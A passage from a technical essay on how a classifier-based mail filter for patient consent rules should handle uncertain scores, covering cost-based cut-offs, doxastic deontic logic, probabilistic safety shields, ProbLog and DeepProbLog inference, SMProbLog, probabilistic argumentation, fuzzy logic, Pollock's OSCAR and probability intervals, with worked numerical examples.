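If a wrong send is nine times as bad as a wrong block, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. The example message, at 0.499, should then clearly be blocked. If a wrong block counts as a loss of 1, blocking the message has an expected loss of 0.501 and sending it has an expected loss of 4.49. The message was a near tie at the 0.5 cut-off only because that cut-off treats both errors as equally bad.

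Legal standards of proof fit the same formula. In civil cases, a threshold of 0.5 implies that a wrong verdict for either side is equally bad. Lawyers often put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 0.9 or 0.95, which implies that convicting an innocent person is 9 or 19 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

With a final cut-off of 0.1, the example message would still be blocked if the health score dropped from 0.9 to 0.2 and the other scores stayed the same. If only the consent score changed, it would have to be about 0.95 for the message to be sent. A filter that turned every score into true or false at 0.5 would send the message at a consent score of 0.51, even though the probability of "forbidden" would still be 0.37.

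The formula extends to a third option, human review. Suppose a review adds a loss of R and the reviewer is always right. Review then has the lowest expected loss if R is less than both (1 − p)B and pS. With B = 1, S = 9 and R = 0.3, this holds for every p between 0.033 and 0.7. The filter would send messages with p below that range, block those above it and give the rest, including the example message, to a person. Real reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the range.

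Different decisions can apply different cut-offs to the same probability. Suppose someone overrides the filter and sends the message. If failing to notify the data officer is 19 times as bad as notifying her needlessly, the cut-off for notification is 0.05, and a probability of 0.499 is far above it. If the filter had already turned "forbidden" into false at 0.5, rule 5 would find no violation and nobody would tell her. An intermediate conclusion that several rules use should therefore keep its probability until each decision has applied its own cut-off.

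All of this assumes p is calibrated. If the true frequency at p = 0.05 were 0.15, the filter would send messages it should block. It is also hard to quantify how bad each kind of error is, particularly when patients could be harmed. But every cut-off implies how bad one error is relative to the other, so a designer who keeps 0.5 has made that judgement without discussing it.

### Complying with one's beliefs and complying with the facts

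Even when the filter chooses the action with the lowest penalty given the available information, that action can still break the rule. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, capture this difference in a logic that combines obligations and prohibitions with statements about what an agent believes ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). Each norm has a weight, and the agent looks for the decision that minimises the total weight of the norms it violates. It can calculate this total relative to its own beliefs (the subjective perspective) or to the actual facts (the objective perspective).

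Their example is a self-driving car with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. One norm, with weight 1, tells the car to move right if an emergency vehicle approaches. Another, with weight 2, forbids moving right if a cyclist is there. The car correctly believes that the emergency vehicle is coming but doesn't know whether there is a cyclist. The violations are:

| Decision | If there is a cyclist | If there is no cyclist | Worst case, given the car's beliefs |
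|---|---|---|---|
| move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The logic uses the worst case that the car's beliefs allow, so staying is subjectively the best decision. But if there is no cyclist, moving right is objectively the best decision, and by staying the car violates a norm it could have obeyed.

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two perspectives coincide under two conditions, provided that every available decision is consistent with the facts. A problem is "local" if whether the agent violates a norm depends only on its beliefs and choices. It is "truthful" if the agent's beliefs about the facts are correct. To make the example local, they reword the norms: move right if you believe that an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and don't move right if you can't rule one out. A car that is unsure about the cyclist then violates no norm by staying where it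 is.

Rewording the norms also changes what they protect. If the car wrongly rules out a cyclist and moves right, it hits the cyclist without violating either of the reworded norms. Requiring truthfulness would exclude this case, but a classifier that makes errors can't meet that requirement. Anyone writing a consent rule faces the same choice. A filter can obey "do not send unless you believe that there is consent" and still send out the records of patients who never agreed. Auditors of the filter have to state whether they count violations relative to the readings or to the facts, because they can find only the first kind in a log of the readings.

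In this logic, the agent believes a statement, rejects it or leaves it open, without assigning it a probability. To connect a classifier, a designer could set two cut-offs so that the agent, for example, believes statements that score at least 0.9, rejects those that score 0.1 or less, and leaves the rest open. Two cut-offs keep more information than one, and for local problems an exact optimiser can still find the best decision. Engesser and Ciabattoni show how to translate such problems into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard format for finding the solution that breaks the least weight of optional constraints. They haven't yet tested the translation experimentally.

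The worst-case rule can be very cautious. Suppose the prohibition on sending has weight 9 and a duty to deliver permitted mail has weight 1. In the example message, identity and consent are open, so sending could violate the prohibition and blocking could violate the duty. The filter blocks the message because violating the prohibition would be worse. It would also block if identity scored 0.11 and consent 0.89, because both would still be open. The probability that sending is forbidden would then be only 1.9%, and the message would be sent under the cost-based cut-off of 0.1. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging because the possibilities that an agent leaves open need not be equally likely. With calibrated scores, the designer can estimate how likely each possibility is and weight it accordingly.

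### Limits per step and risk over a whole run

Even with a cut-off of 0.1 for each message, the risk over many messages can exceed 10%. If the filter sends 50 messages, each with an independent 9% chance of being forbidden, the chance that at least one is forbidden is 1 − 0.91⁵⁰, or about 99%.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for agents that act in a sequence of steps. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model that gives the probability of each outcome of every action. A shield is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces it if it is too risky. One common type compares the proposed action with the safest available one and blocks it if the added risk exceeds a limit.

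In one of their examples, the agent passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster, and in the third it faces a 10% chance whatever it does. The total risk for the run is between 10% and 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. Either risky choice adds nine percentage points to the lowest risk achievable from that state. A shield that allows up to ten added points per step permits both choices, so the total risk can reach 27.1%, which exceeds an overall limit of 20%.

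The same thing happened in their experiments. In a power-management task, an agent that ignored safety had a 47.9% risk of a bad outcome. Adding a per-step shield didn't change that risk, whether the limit for the whole run was 1%, 5% or 20%. In other tasks, the same type of shield was so strict that it blocked nearly everything the agent tried. A per-step shield may keep a run within its limit, but it doesn't guarantee this.

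Shields that account for the whole run did better. One of them adds an action to its permitted set as the agent works only if the worst run the set would then allow stays within the limit. In the power-management task, it reduced the risk to 1.0%, 4.7% and 6.2% under the three limits, while allowing 79% to 87% of the agent's choices. A shield that permitted only the safest actions allowed 77%, so under the strictest limit the first shield allowed only slightly more.

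Heck and colleagues also prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are situations in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe agent alone. Suppose an agent is equally likely to enter either of two rooms, each room has a safe action and a disastrous one, and the limit is 50%. An agent that chooses the disastrous action in only one room is within the limit, while an agent that chooses it in both is certain to cause a disaster. The shield sees only the room the agent has entered. If it blocks the disastrous action there, it may be interfering with an agent that would have chosen the safe action in the other room. If it allows the disastrous action in both rooms, it may fail to stop an agent that always chooses it.

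Their shields need a complete model of the environment, which a mail filter doesn't have. The filter can instead keep a running total of the probability that each message it sends is forbidden. If each probability is accurate given everything that happened before, the chance of sending at least one forbidden message can't exceed the total. To keep that chance at or below 5% over 50 messages, the filter could send all 50 at 0.1% each, or one at 3% and 49 at about 0.04% each.

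Whether an organisation needs such a limit for the whole run depends on how the harm adds up. If 50 wrongly sent messages are exactly 50 times as bad as one, the cost-based cut-off already minimises the expected harm, and the organisation accepts a near certainty of at least one mistake in order to deliver the other messages. The limit matters when the first violation causes most of the harm, for example because the organisation loses its licence.

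## Carrying probabilities through the rules with probabilistic logic programming

A filter that applies its cut-off only to the final verdict must first combine five scores into one probability. Probabilistic logic programming is one way to do this. The programmer writes rules as in Prolog and attaches probabilities to some of the facts, and the system calculates the probability of each conclusion. ProbLog, a probabilistic extension of Prolog from 2007, can express the whole message filter in a few lines.

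### Possible worlds

```
0.9::h.   0.8::i.   0.95::x.   0.3::c.   0.1::w.
sent.
d :- h, i.
standing :- c, \+ w.
forbidden :- d, x, \+ standing.
notify :- sent, forbidden.
```

Here `0.9::h` means that the fact `h` has a probability of 0.9, `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and `\+` means "it does not follow that". Consent is "standing" if the patient gave it and has not withdrawn it. The fact `sent` comes from the mail log and covers the case where someone has overridden the filter.

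*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) describes how a probabilistic logic program calculates the probability of a conclusion. The program treats each probabilistic fact as an independent event, an assumption that real classifiers may not satisfy. Choosing true or false for every fact gives a possible world, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of those choices. Within a world, each fact is either true or false, so the rules apply as they would to ordinary facts. The probability of a conclusion is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it follows.

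The filter has 32 worlds, and sending is forbidden in three of them. Each of those three worlds has h, i and x true, and the probability that h, i and x are all true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684.

| Consent (c) | Withdrawn (w) | Probability of the world |
|---|---|---|
| false | false | 0.684 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.4309 |
| false | true | 0.684 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.0479 |
| true | true | 0.684 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0205 |

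The total is 0.499, the figure already used for late cutting. One line gives the same result:

**0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.499**

The probability that consent stands is 0.3 × 0.9. The program negates the exception, so the calculation uses 1 minus the exception's probability.

The duty to notify the data officer holds in the same three worlds, so its probability is also 0.499.

ProbLog can also work backwards from evidence. If a lawyer finds that sending the example message is permitted, ProbLog discards the three worlds in the table and rescales the probabilities of the others to add up to 1. The probability that consent stands rises from 0.27 to 0.54, and the probability that the message identifies nobody rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

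ProbLog, like defeasible logic, treats whatever it can't derive as false. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) call this negation as failure in a longer version of their paper. Suppose the program holds scores for many messages, but the consent classifier crashed on one of them. ProbLog then treats consent as certainly absent for that message, and the probability of "forbidden" rises to 0.684. If the health classifier crashed instead, the probability drops to zero and the filter sends the message. It is safer to hold such a message back or to give the missing predicate a default probability.

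### How ProbLog calculates the answer

Listing every world works for five predicates but not for 50. Manhaeve and colleagues describe four steps that usually avoid it:

1. Grounding. The system replaces the variables in the rules with the particular message and people in question, and keeps only the rules that matter for the query. For "forbidden", it leaves out the rule about notification.
2. Collecting the proofs. It writes all the ways of reaching the conclusion as one formula, here h ∧ i ∧ x ∧ (¬c ∨ w).
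3. Compiling. It converts the formula into a circuit of "and" and "or" nodes.
4. Evaluating. It puts the probabilities at the inputs of the circuit, multiplies at every "and" and adds at every "or".

The third step is necessary because adding and multiplying give the right answer only for formulas of a certain shape. Totis, De Raedt and Kimmig (2023), in *SMProbLog*, list the conditions for one common type of circuit. The branches of an "or" must exclude each other, and the branches of an "and" must have no facts in common. (All the branches of an "or" must also mention the same facts.)

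The filter's formula, ¬c ∨ w, breaks the first condition because ¬c and w can both be true. Adding their probabilities gives 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, which counts the overlap twice. The compiler can replace the formula with ¬c ∨ (c ∧ w), whose branches exclude each other, so the sum is the correct 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73. The system can reuse the finished circuit for every message that falls under the same rules, since only the input probabilities change.

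### Why multiplying rule by rule can fail

Passing each conclusion's probability on to the next rule, instead of using the circuit, fails when two rules depend on the same fact, just as it does with error rates.

Suppose a message counts as sensitive if it contains health information and identifies a person, or if it contains health information and goes to an external recipient. For the example message, the first route has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the second 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If the two were independent, the probability that at least one holds would be 1 − 0.28 × 0.145 = 0.959. But both routes need health information, so the conclusion can't be more probable than h, which has probability 0.9. The correct value is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.891. Treating the routes as independent therefore gives a 4.1% chance that the message is not sensitive, when the correct figure is 10.9%.

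The error grows with the number of routes. If ten routes all need h, and each also needs a different fact with a probability of 0.5, the shortcut gives 99.7%. The correct figure is 89.9%, and adding more routes could not raise it above 90%.

The shortcut can also give too low a probability. Under the rule that adults consent for themselves and parents consent for minors, consent is valid whatever the patient's age if the file is certain to contain both consents. But if the classifier gives a 0.5 probability that the patient is an adult, each route to valid consent has a probability of 0.5, and treating the routes as independent gives 0.75 instead of 1.

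A conclusion can be more probable than any single argument for it. Prakken defines an argument's probability as the probability that all its premises and conclusions are true. The two arguments for "sensitive" then have probabilities of 0.72 and 0.855, but the conclusion has a probability of 0.891 because it needs only one of them to hold.

### Why exact inference is hard

Calculating the probability of a formula means adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of facts that make it true. Totis and colleagues note that this problem is #P-complete in general. It is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are each easy to check, and no known method is fast in every case.

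A second obstacle, described in *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (Valentin, Werner and colleagues, 2025), is that the formula itself can become exponentially large before any counting starts. Suppose a rule forbids storing a file anywhere from which it could reach an outsider through a chain of departments, and a classifier estimates whether each department forwards files to each of the others. The number of possible chains can grow exponentially with the number of departments. The chains also share links, so the system can't treat them as independent.

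Their algorithm, DPNL, never writes the formula down. It fixes one reading at a time and then consults an "oracle", a function that checks whether the readings so far already settle the answer. For the example message it might go like this:

- If x is false, sending is not forbidden, whatever the other four readings are. This disposes of 16 worlds at once.
- If x is true but i is false, or if both are true but h is false, sending is again not forbidden.
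- If h, i and x are all true and c is false, sending is forbidden, and the algorithm never has to look at w.
- Only if c is true as well does w matter.

The algorithm reaches six end points instead of 32 and calculates 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.499.

Valentin and colleagues prove that DPNL always finishes and gives the exact probability, provided that the oracle is never wrong. How much work DPNL saves depends on the oracle. An oracle that returns "unknown" until every reading is fixed is valid but saves no work, and one that tries every remaining combination to check whether a case is settled is too slow. For sums of handwritten numbers, they build the oracle from ordinary right-to-left addition, so it can reject a combination of digits before all of them are fixed.

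They also describe an approximate version with a guaranteed limit on the error, which they say earlier approximations lacked. This is often enough for a filter. With a cut-off of 0.1, a filter could stop calculating once it had found the worlds where h, i and x are true and c is false, because their probability of 0.479 already puts the total above the cut-off.

### Neural predicates

In the program above, someone has to copy in the classifiers' scores. DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues built on ProbLog, lets the program call the networks itself through neural predicates, whose probabilities come from neural networks. During grounding, the system runs a neural predicate's network on the input and uses the output as the probability. The remaining steps are the same as in ProbLog.

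A neural predicate can also choose between several classes, such as the digits 0 to 9, whose probabilities add up to 1. The filter could use this to replace c and w with a single network that distinguishes three situations: the patient never consented (0.70), the consent stands (0.27), or the patient has withdrawn it (0.03). The probability of "forbidden" would still be 0.499, but the program would no longer have worlds in which a patient withdraws a consent that she never gave. The network's output layer makes the probabilities add up to 1, but they may still be poorly calibrated.

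Networks connected to the rules can also be trained on conclusions alone. Manhaeve and colleagues trained a digit reader on pairs of images labeled only with the sum of their digits. A picture of a 3 and a picture of a 5, for example, were labeled 8.

This works because the circuit can calculate derivatives along with probabilities. The derivative for a predicate is the rate at which the conclusion's probability changes as that predicate's score changes. Each node of the circuit carries a pair (p, p′), where p is a probability and p′ its derivative. An "or" node adds the pairs, and an "and" node combines them by the product rule from calculus:

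**(p, p′) and (q, q′) give (pq, p′q + pq′)**

They illustrate this with a game in which a player tosses two coins, draws a ball from an urn, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin shows heads. A network that has never seen a labelled coin gives the first coin a 0.9 probability of heads and the second 0.2, and the current estimate for a red ball is 0.5. The probability of winning is therefore 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96. Its derivative is 0.4 with respect to the first coin's probability of heads and 0.05 with respect to the second's. The second coin matters less because the first will probably show heads, which is enough to win.

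For the message filter, the derivatives of the probability of "forbidden" are:

| Predicate | Score | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| h (health) | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| i (identifies) | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| x (external) | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| c (consent) | 0.3 | −0.62 |
| w (withdrawn) | 0.1 | 0.21 |

Ignoring the minus sign, each derivative is the probability that the predicate is pivotal. If a lawyer labels the message as permitted, training lowers the scores for h, i, x and w and raises the score for c, with the strongest adjustments to the predicates most likely to be pivotal. The standard training method for neural networks then adjusts the weights inside each classifier.

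It is impossible to tell from a single verdict which classifier was wrong, so the correction goto all of them, including those that were right. Training on many different messages should usually fix this, but not always. Because the formula treats h, i and x alike, if three networks all read the whole message and learn only from verdicts, the network for health information could learn to recognise identity, and the other way round. Many of the explanations would then be wrong even though every verdict was right. Labelling some messages for each predicate separately makes this much less likely.

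ProbLog can also estimate an ordinary probability from incomplete records. In an example from Totis and colleagues, a neighbour calls if the alarm rings and she is at home. Of 100 records, she was away in 50, called in 14, and was at home but didn't call in 36. No record states directly whether the alarm rang. The learner starts with a guess of 0.4 for the probability that it rang. It counts the 50 records in which she was away as 50 × 0.4 = 20 alarms, adds the 14 in which she called, and gets a new estimate of 0.34. The next round gives 0.31, and the estimates settle at 0.28. An organisation could use the same method to estimate how often patients consent from old cases that record only the verdict.

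### Priorities as negation

ProbLog has no priority relation between rules. To translate one, the programmer gives the weaker rule an extra condition: that the stronger rule does not apply. For the filter's rules 2, 3 and 4, this gives:

```
r4 :- d, x, w.
r3 :- c, \+ r4.
r2 :- d, x, \+ r3.
forbidden :- r2.
forbidden :- r4.
```

This version is longer than the first program but follows the written rules more closely, so it is easier to check against them. It also gives 0.499. Calculating rule by rule would give the wrong probability here because r2 and r4 both depend on d, x and w. Treating the two rules as independent gives 0.534, which moves the example message above a cut-off of 0.5.

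Totis and colleagues use a simpler translation for rules with opposite conclusions. They collect the reasons for a statement under one name and the reasons against it under another, and accept the statement if there is a reason for it and none against. In their example, a traveller has a 0.2 probability of making a risky journey, which infects her with probability 0.4. She has a 0.7 probability of being vaccinated, and vaccination prevents infection with probability 0.33. Her risk of infection is 0.2 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.33) = 6.2%, compared with 8% without the vaccine. Because a reason against always wins, this translation doesn't suit the filter, where consent defeats the prohibition and withdrawal defeats consent, so the priorities need separate levels.

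Rules can have probabilities too, as in the traveller example. ProbLog treats a rule with a probability of 0.9 as a rule that always holds but has one extra condition, a fact with a probability of 0.9. If lawyers are 90% confident that the hospital's consent form is legally valid, the probability of standing consent falls from 0.27 to 0.243, and the probability of "forbidden" rises to 0.518.

The programmer has to decide whether to represent this doubt as one fact shared by all messages or as a separate fact for each. Suppose 50 messages are sent, all relying on consents given on that form and all forbidden without valid consent. The form is either valid for all 50 or for none, so the chance that at least one message was forbidden is 10%. With a separate fact for each message, the program would calculate that chance as 99.5%.

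### Rules that block each other

The translation works as long as the negations don't form a loop. They do form one when two rules conflict and neither has priority, because each then requires that the other does not apply. Take the park where vehicles are forbidden to enter but have to enter in an emergency, and suppose a classifier gives "emergency" a score of 0.3:

```
vehicle.   0.3::emergency.
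forbidden :- vehicle, \+ required.
required :- emergency, \+ forbidden.
```

Without an emergency, entering is forbidden. With one, there are two consistent answers: either entering is forbidden and the second rule doesn't apply, or entering is required and the first rule doesn't apply. Each answer is a stable model, which means that if we treat every statement outside it as false, the rules derive exactly the statements in it. ProbLog doesn't accept this program because it assumes that the facts of a world determine whether every other statement in that world is true.

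*SMProbLog* (Totis, Kimmig and De Raedt, 2021) extends ProbLog to such programs by dividing a world's probability equally among its stable models. In the park example, the emergency world has probability 0.3, so each of its two models gets 0.15. "Forbidden" then has probability 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85.

SMProbLog differs from systems that assign probabilities to the stable models directly and then rescale the total to 1. In the park example, such a system would give the three models weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 1.3. After rescaling, the probability of an emergency would be 0.6 / 1.3 = 0.46, although there is no new evidence about the emergency. SMProbLog keeps the probability at the classifier's score of 0.3.

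Another option is to report a range. This is the credal semantics, which Totis and colleagues mention but don't adopt. The lower end counts the worlds in which the conclusion holds in every stable model, and the upper end counts those in which it holds in at least one. Defeasible logic, which derives neither conclusion when the rules conflict, gives a third answer if one applies it world by world:

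| Method | Entering is forbidden | Entering is required |
|---|---|---|
| SMProbLog | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Range | 0.7 to 1 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Defeasible logic in each world | 0.7 | 0 |

Totis and colleagues justify the equal split by the principle of maximum entropy, which favours the most even distribution when there is no reason to prefer another. They argue that the choice between the models is a matter of logical consistency rather than belief. This is hard to defend for norms. The 0.3 describes a fact about the world that someone could check, but the split describes a gap in the park's rules, and no evidence about vehicles will show that each model holds half the time.

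The split also depends on details that should be irrelevant. Suppose a vehicle that has to enter may use either the north gate or the south gate, and the program contains a similar loop for that choice. The emergency world then has three stable models, two of which require entry, so adding the second gate raises the probability of "required" from 0.15 to 0.2. The range stays the same. A range is less convenient because it may lie on both sides of the cut-off, but then the answer depends on how someone resolves the conflict, and the owner of the rules should add a priority.

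A loop can also leave a world with no stable model. Suppose one clause of a policy forbids everything the policy does not regulate, another counts everything forbidden as regulated, and no other clause covers a particular message. If the message is not regulated, the first clause forbids it, which makes it regulated. If it is regulated, the first clause doesn't apply and nothing else makes it regulated, so neither answer is consistent.

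Totis and colleagues exclude programs with such worlds because the probability of those worlds would be lost. Rescaling the probabilities of the remaining worlds would hide the problem and change the classifiers' scores. Rescaling makes sense only when the facts in the missing worlds can't occur together in reality. If they can, someone has to correct the rules.

### What a probable obligation means

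Research on probabilistic argumentation deals with the same conflicts by treating a chain of rules that leads to a conclusion as an argument. Arguments can attack each other, and a labelling marks each one as accepted, rejected or undecided. *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (Riveret, Baroni and colleagues, 2017) adds a fourth label for arguments that are absent from the case.

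This separates two kinds of uncertainty. In their example, a scientist relies on a program running on a distant machine with a solar panel and a battery. If she receives notices that both power sources have failed, she can conclude that the program isn't running. The first uncertainty is whether the notices will arrive. The second arises if they don't, because she then has two conflicting default assumptions, one that the program is running and one that it isn't, and knowing exactly which notices she has doesn't settle the question. A classifier's score expresses the first kind of uncertainty, while the missing priority in the park example causes the second.

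Riveret, Oren and Sartor (2020), in *A Probabilistic Deontic Argumentation Framework*, use this approach to explain what "probably obligatory" means. They define the probability of an obligation as the probability that the facts trigger the norm and nothing defeats it. In their example, a park forbids vehicles to enter unless there is an emergency. A vehicle is either at the entrance or not, and the sensors indicate an emergency, no emergency, or an undecided case. If all six combinations are equally likely, the prohibition holds with probability 1/6, or 1/3 once a vehicle is at the entrance.

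When a vehicle is present, entering is also permitted with probability 1/3 and undecided with probability 1/3, so the probability that the prohibition does not hold is 2/3, twice the probability of a permission. In ProbLog the two are always equal, because entering is either forbidden or permitted in every world. A park barrier that opens whenever the system can't show that entering is forbidden also opens in the undecided third of cases.

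The example then includes the possibility that the vehicle enters. A violation leads to a fine and to a contrary-to-duty obligation to stop driving. The probability of a violation is 1/6 if a vehicle is at the entrance and 1/3 if it has entered. The fine and the duty to stop have the same probabilities as the violation. The figures only illustrate the method, since they come from treating all outcomes as equally likely. Under that assumption, a driver is just as likely to enter without an emergency as with one.

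In the example, the prohibition holds with probability 1/3 once a vehicle is at the entrance, and drivers obey it half the time when it holds. People easily confuse these two probabilities, but how often a rule applies does not determine how often people obey it when it does.

Neither number describes how strong the obligation is. The example message has a 0.499 probability of being forbidden, but if it is forbidden, the prohibition applies in full and sending the message does as much harm as sending any other forbidden message. The cost calculation represented that harm with a separate number, S. Suppose sending one message has a 90% chance of breaking a rule with weight 1, and sending another has a 10% chance of breaking a rule with weight 9. The expected cost is 0.9 in both cases, but an auditor should expect nine times as many violations among messages of the first kind, so the log should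 store the probability and the weight separately.

In the utilitarian tradition, by contrast, an act is obligatory if it has the highest expected utility of those available. Riveret and colleagues set this sense aside because they want to know what a given set of norms establishes. If wrongly sending the example message is nine times as bad as wrongly blocking it, blocking it is obligatory in the utilitarian sense, even though it is slightly more likely than not that no rule forbids sending it.

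Probabilities attached to rules can also describe the minds and behaviour of simulated agents and their uncertain environment, as in Riveret, Rotolo and Sartor's *Probabilistic rule-based argumentation for norm-governed learning agents* (2012). The agents learn by reinforcement, and the paper models how norms emerge among them and become internalised. A high probability on an agent's rule can then mean that the agent tends to act on it, which is no evidence that the norm is valid. Riveret, Gao and colleagues extend this approach in *A probabilistic argumentation framework for reinforcement learning agents* by expressing Markov decision processes as arguments.

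In court, the uncertainty may be about what the judge will accept. Sneyers, De Schreye and Frühwirth extend defeasible logic with probabilities and run it in a probabilistic logic programming language, which automates calculations that earlier researchers had done by hand. Those researchers had suggested estimating the probabilities by statistically analysing a judge's past decisions. Such a probability predicts the judge's decision, so a value of 0.8 for "this form counts as consent" may reflect a judge who is consistently wrong about the law.

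The difference between a duty and compliance with it matters when someone overrides the filter. The filter's program treats `sent` as a plain fact, so the duty to notify keeps its probability of 0.499. But the sender may know whether the patient agreed, in which case the override is evidence about whether sending was permitted. Suppose senders override 40% of the blocks on messages like this one when sending is permitted, and 5% when it is forbidden. Out of 1,000 such messages, senders would then override the block on about 200 permitted messages and 25 forbidden ones. After an override, the probability that sending was forbidden is 25/225, or about 11%. This is still above the cut-off of 0.05 for notifying the data officer, but an organisation that reported 0.499 would overstate the number of violations more than fourfold.

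## Fuzzy logic, weighted rules, probability intervals and prediction sets

ProbLog's result of 0.499 for the example message depends on the assumptions that the five predicates are independent, the scores are calibrated and the rules are certain. Other methods drop or replace some of these assumptions. Given the same five scores, they produce 0.7, 0.45, a range from 0.35 to 0.80, or a set containing both verdicts. These results mean different things, so a cut-off that suits one can be wrong for another.

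### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The degree of "not a" is 1 − a, and two common versions calculate "and" and "or" as follows:

| | a and b | a or b |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-based logic | the smaller of a and b | the larger of a and b |
| Łukasiewicz logic | a + b − 1, but at least 0 | a + b, but at most 1 |

In the filter's formula, "no standing consent" (¬c ∨ w) combines the values 0.7 and 0.1. Minimum-based logic gives this part 0.7, and the whole formula gets the smallest of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.7, which is **0.7**. Łukasiewicz logic gives this part 0.8, and the whole formula gets 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.95 + 0.8 − 3 = **0.45**.

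The 0.7 is the degree to which the prohibition's least satisfied condition holds. The 0.45 is 1 minus the shortfalls of all four conditions (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.2). Neither number is a probability, although systems often calculate such numbers from probabilities. *ULLER* (van Krieken, Badreddine and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common language for neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logical rules. The same formula can be interpreted in three ways in this language. The classical interpretation uses the network's most likely answer, the probabilistic one averages over all its answers, and the fuzzy one treats the network's probability as a degree of truth.

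No formula can always give the probability that two statements are both true from their individual probabilities alone. Suppose a statement A has a probability of 0.5. Then "A and A" has a probability of 0.5, while "A and not A" has a probability of 0. The inputs are 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so any such formula gives the same answer for both. Minimum-based logic gives 0.5, which is right only for "A and A", and Łukasiewicz logic gives 0, which is right only for "A and not A".

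A fuzzy value can therefore be used as a probability only when the predicates are related in a particular way. The minimum is correct for "and" when the less probable predicate guarantees the other. The Łukasiewicz "and" is correct when the two predicates are never both false, and its "or" is correct when they are never both true. Van Krieken and colleagues use dice to make a related point about their language, ULLER. The chance that one throw is both a six and even is 1/6, which is also the minimum of 1/6 and 1/2. If the six and the even number must come from separate throws, the chance is 1/12, but the minimum is still 1/6. In ULLER, the programmer must state whether two conditions refer to the same throw.

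Conclusions that use a predicate twice cause problems for both logics, as two earlier examples show. In one, a message is sensitive if it contains health information and either identifies a person or goes outside. In the other, the file contains both a patient's and a parent's consent, and the patient is equally likely to be an adult or a minor.

| Conclusion | Minimum-based | Łukasiewicz | Probability |
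|---|---|---|---|
| the message is sensitive | 0.9 | 1 | 0.891 |
| the consent is valid | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.891 assumes independence. The Łukasiewicz value also depends on how the programmer words the rules. The longer ProbLog program, which wrote each priority as a negation, gave the same probability as the short formula. Under Łukasiewicz logic, the longer program gives 0.35 instead of 0.45, so with a cut-off of 0.4, whether the message is sent would depend on the wording.

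Fuzzy logic is attractive mainly because it is fast. It needs one pass through the rules, whereas van Krieken and colleagues call exact probabilistic calculation intractable in most practical cases. A designer might accept fuzzy values just to sort messages for review. Even then, minimum-based logic considers only the weakest condition, so the example message would keep its 0.7 if the identity score fell from 0.8 to 0.71 or rose to 1. Łukasiewicz logic has the opposite weakness. It gives a prohibition with ten conditions at 0.9 a value of 0, although the probability would be 35% if the conditions were independent.

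### Pollock's weakest link

The philosopher John Pollock similarly held that an argument is as strong as its weakest link, so adding steps does not weaken it if they are at least as strong as that link. His program OSCAR, which he describes in *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, gives each reason a strength between 0 and 1. For example, seeing that something is the case is a reason of strength 0.98 to believe it.

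These strengths are on a different scale from probabilities. OSCAR also assumes that facts tend to persist, so believing something at one time is a reason to believe it still holds after a time t. The strength of that reason is 2dᵗ − 1, where d is a decay factor. If dᵗ is the probability that the fact still holds, a strength of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%. On this scale, the filter's 0.9 for health information becomes 0.8, and its 0.7 for the absence of consent becomes 0.4. The weakest link is then 0.4, which converts back to a probability of 0.7, the same result as minimum-based logic.

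The principle is appealing partly because people do rely on conclusions with many premises. If an accountant adds up 100 invoices and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are. She signs the accounts anyway, even though that probability seems too low to justify it.

But she needs to know only that the total is roughly right, and a few misread invoices seldom change that. By contrast, when all the conditions of a prohibition hold, misreading any one of them changes the conclusion. The weakest-link principle does not account for how independent errors add up across those conditions. It gives the right probability when the readings are either all correct or all wrong, for example because they come from one scan that is either legible or not.

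OSCAR's treatment of unreliable readings may be more useful to the filter than the strengths it assigns to arguments. Pollock distinguishes reasons to believe the opposite of a conclusion from reasons to distrust the step that led to it. If an object looks red under red light, the light isn't evidence that the object isn't red, but it makes the object's appearance unreliable evidence of its color. Likewise, a badly scanned consent form isn't evidence that the patient refused. The filter should discard the reading and look for other evidence, which it can't do if its only options are "consent" and "no consent".

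### Probability intervals

A more cautious approach is to calculate the lowest and highest probability that the scores allow, whatever the dependence between them. Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, give the limits for n statements:

- The probability that all are true is at least the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative. It is at most the smallest of the probabilities.
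- The probability that at least one is true is at least the largest of the probabilities. It is at most their sum, or 1 if the sum is greater.

For the example message, "no standing consent" is true if there was no consent (0.7) or consent was withdrawn (0.1), so its probability is between 0.7 and 0.8. Sending is forbidden if this holds along with h, i and x:

**lowest: 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.95 + 0.7 − 3 = 0.35**

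**highest: the smallest of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.8 = 0.80**

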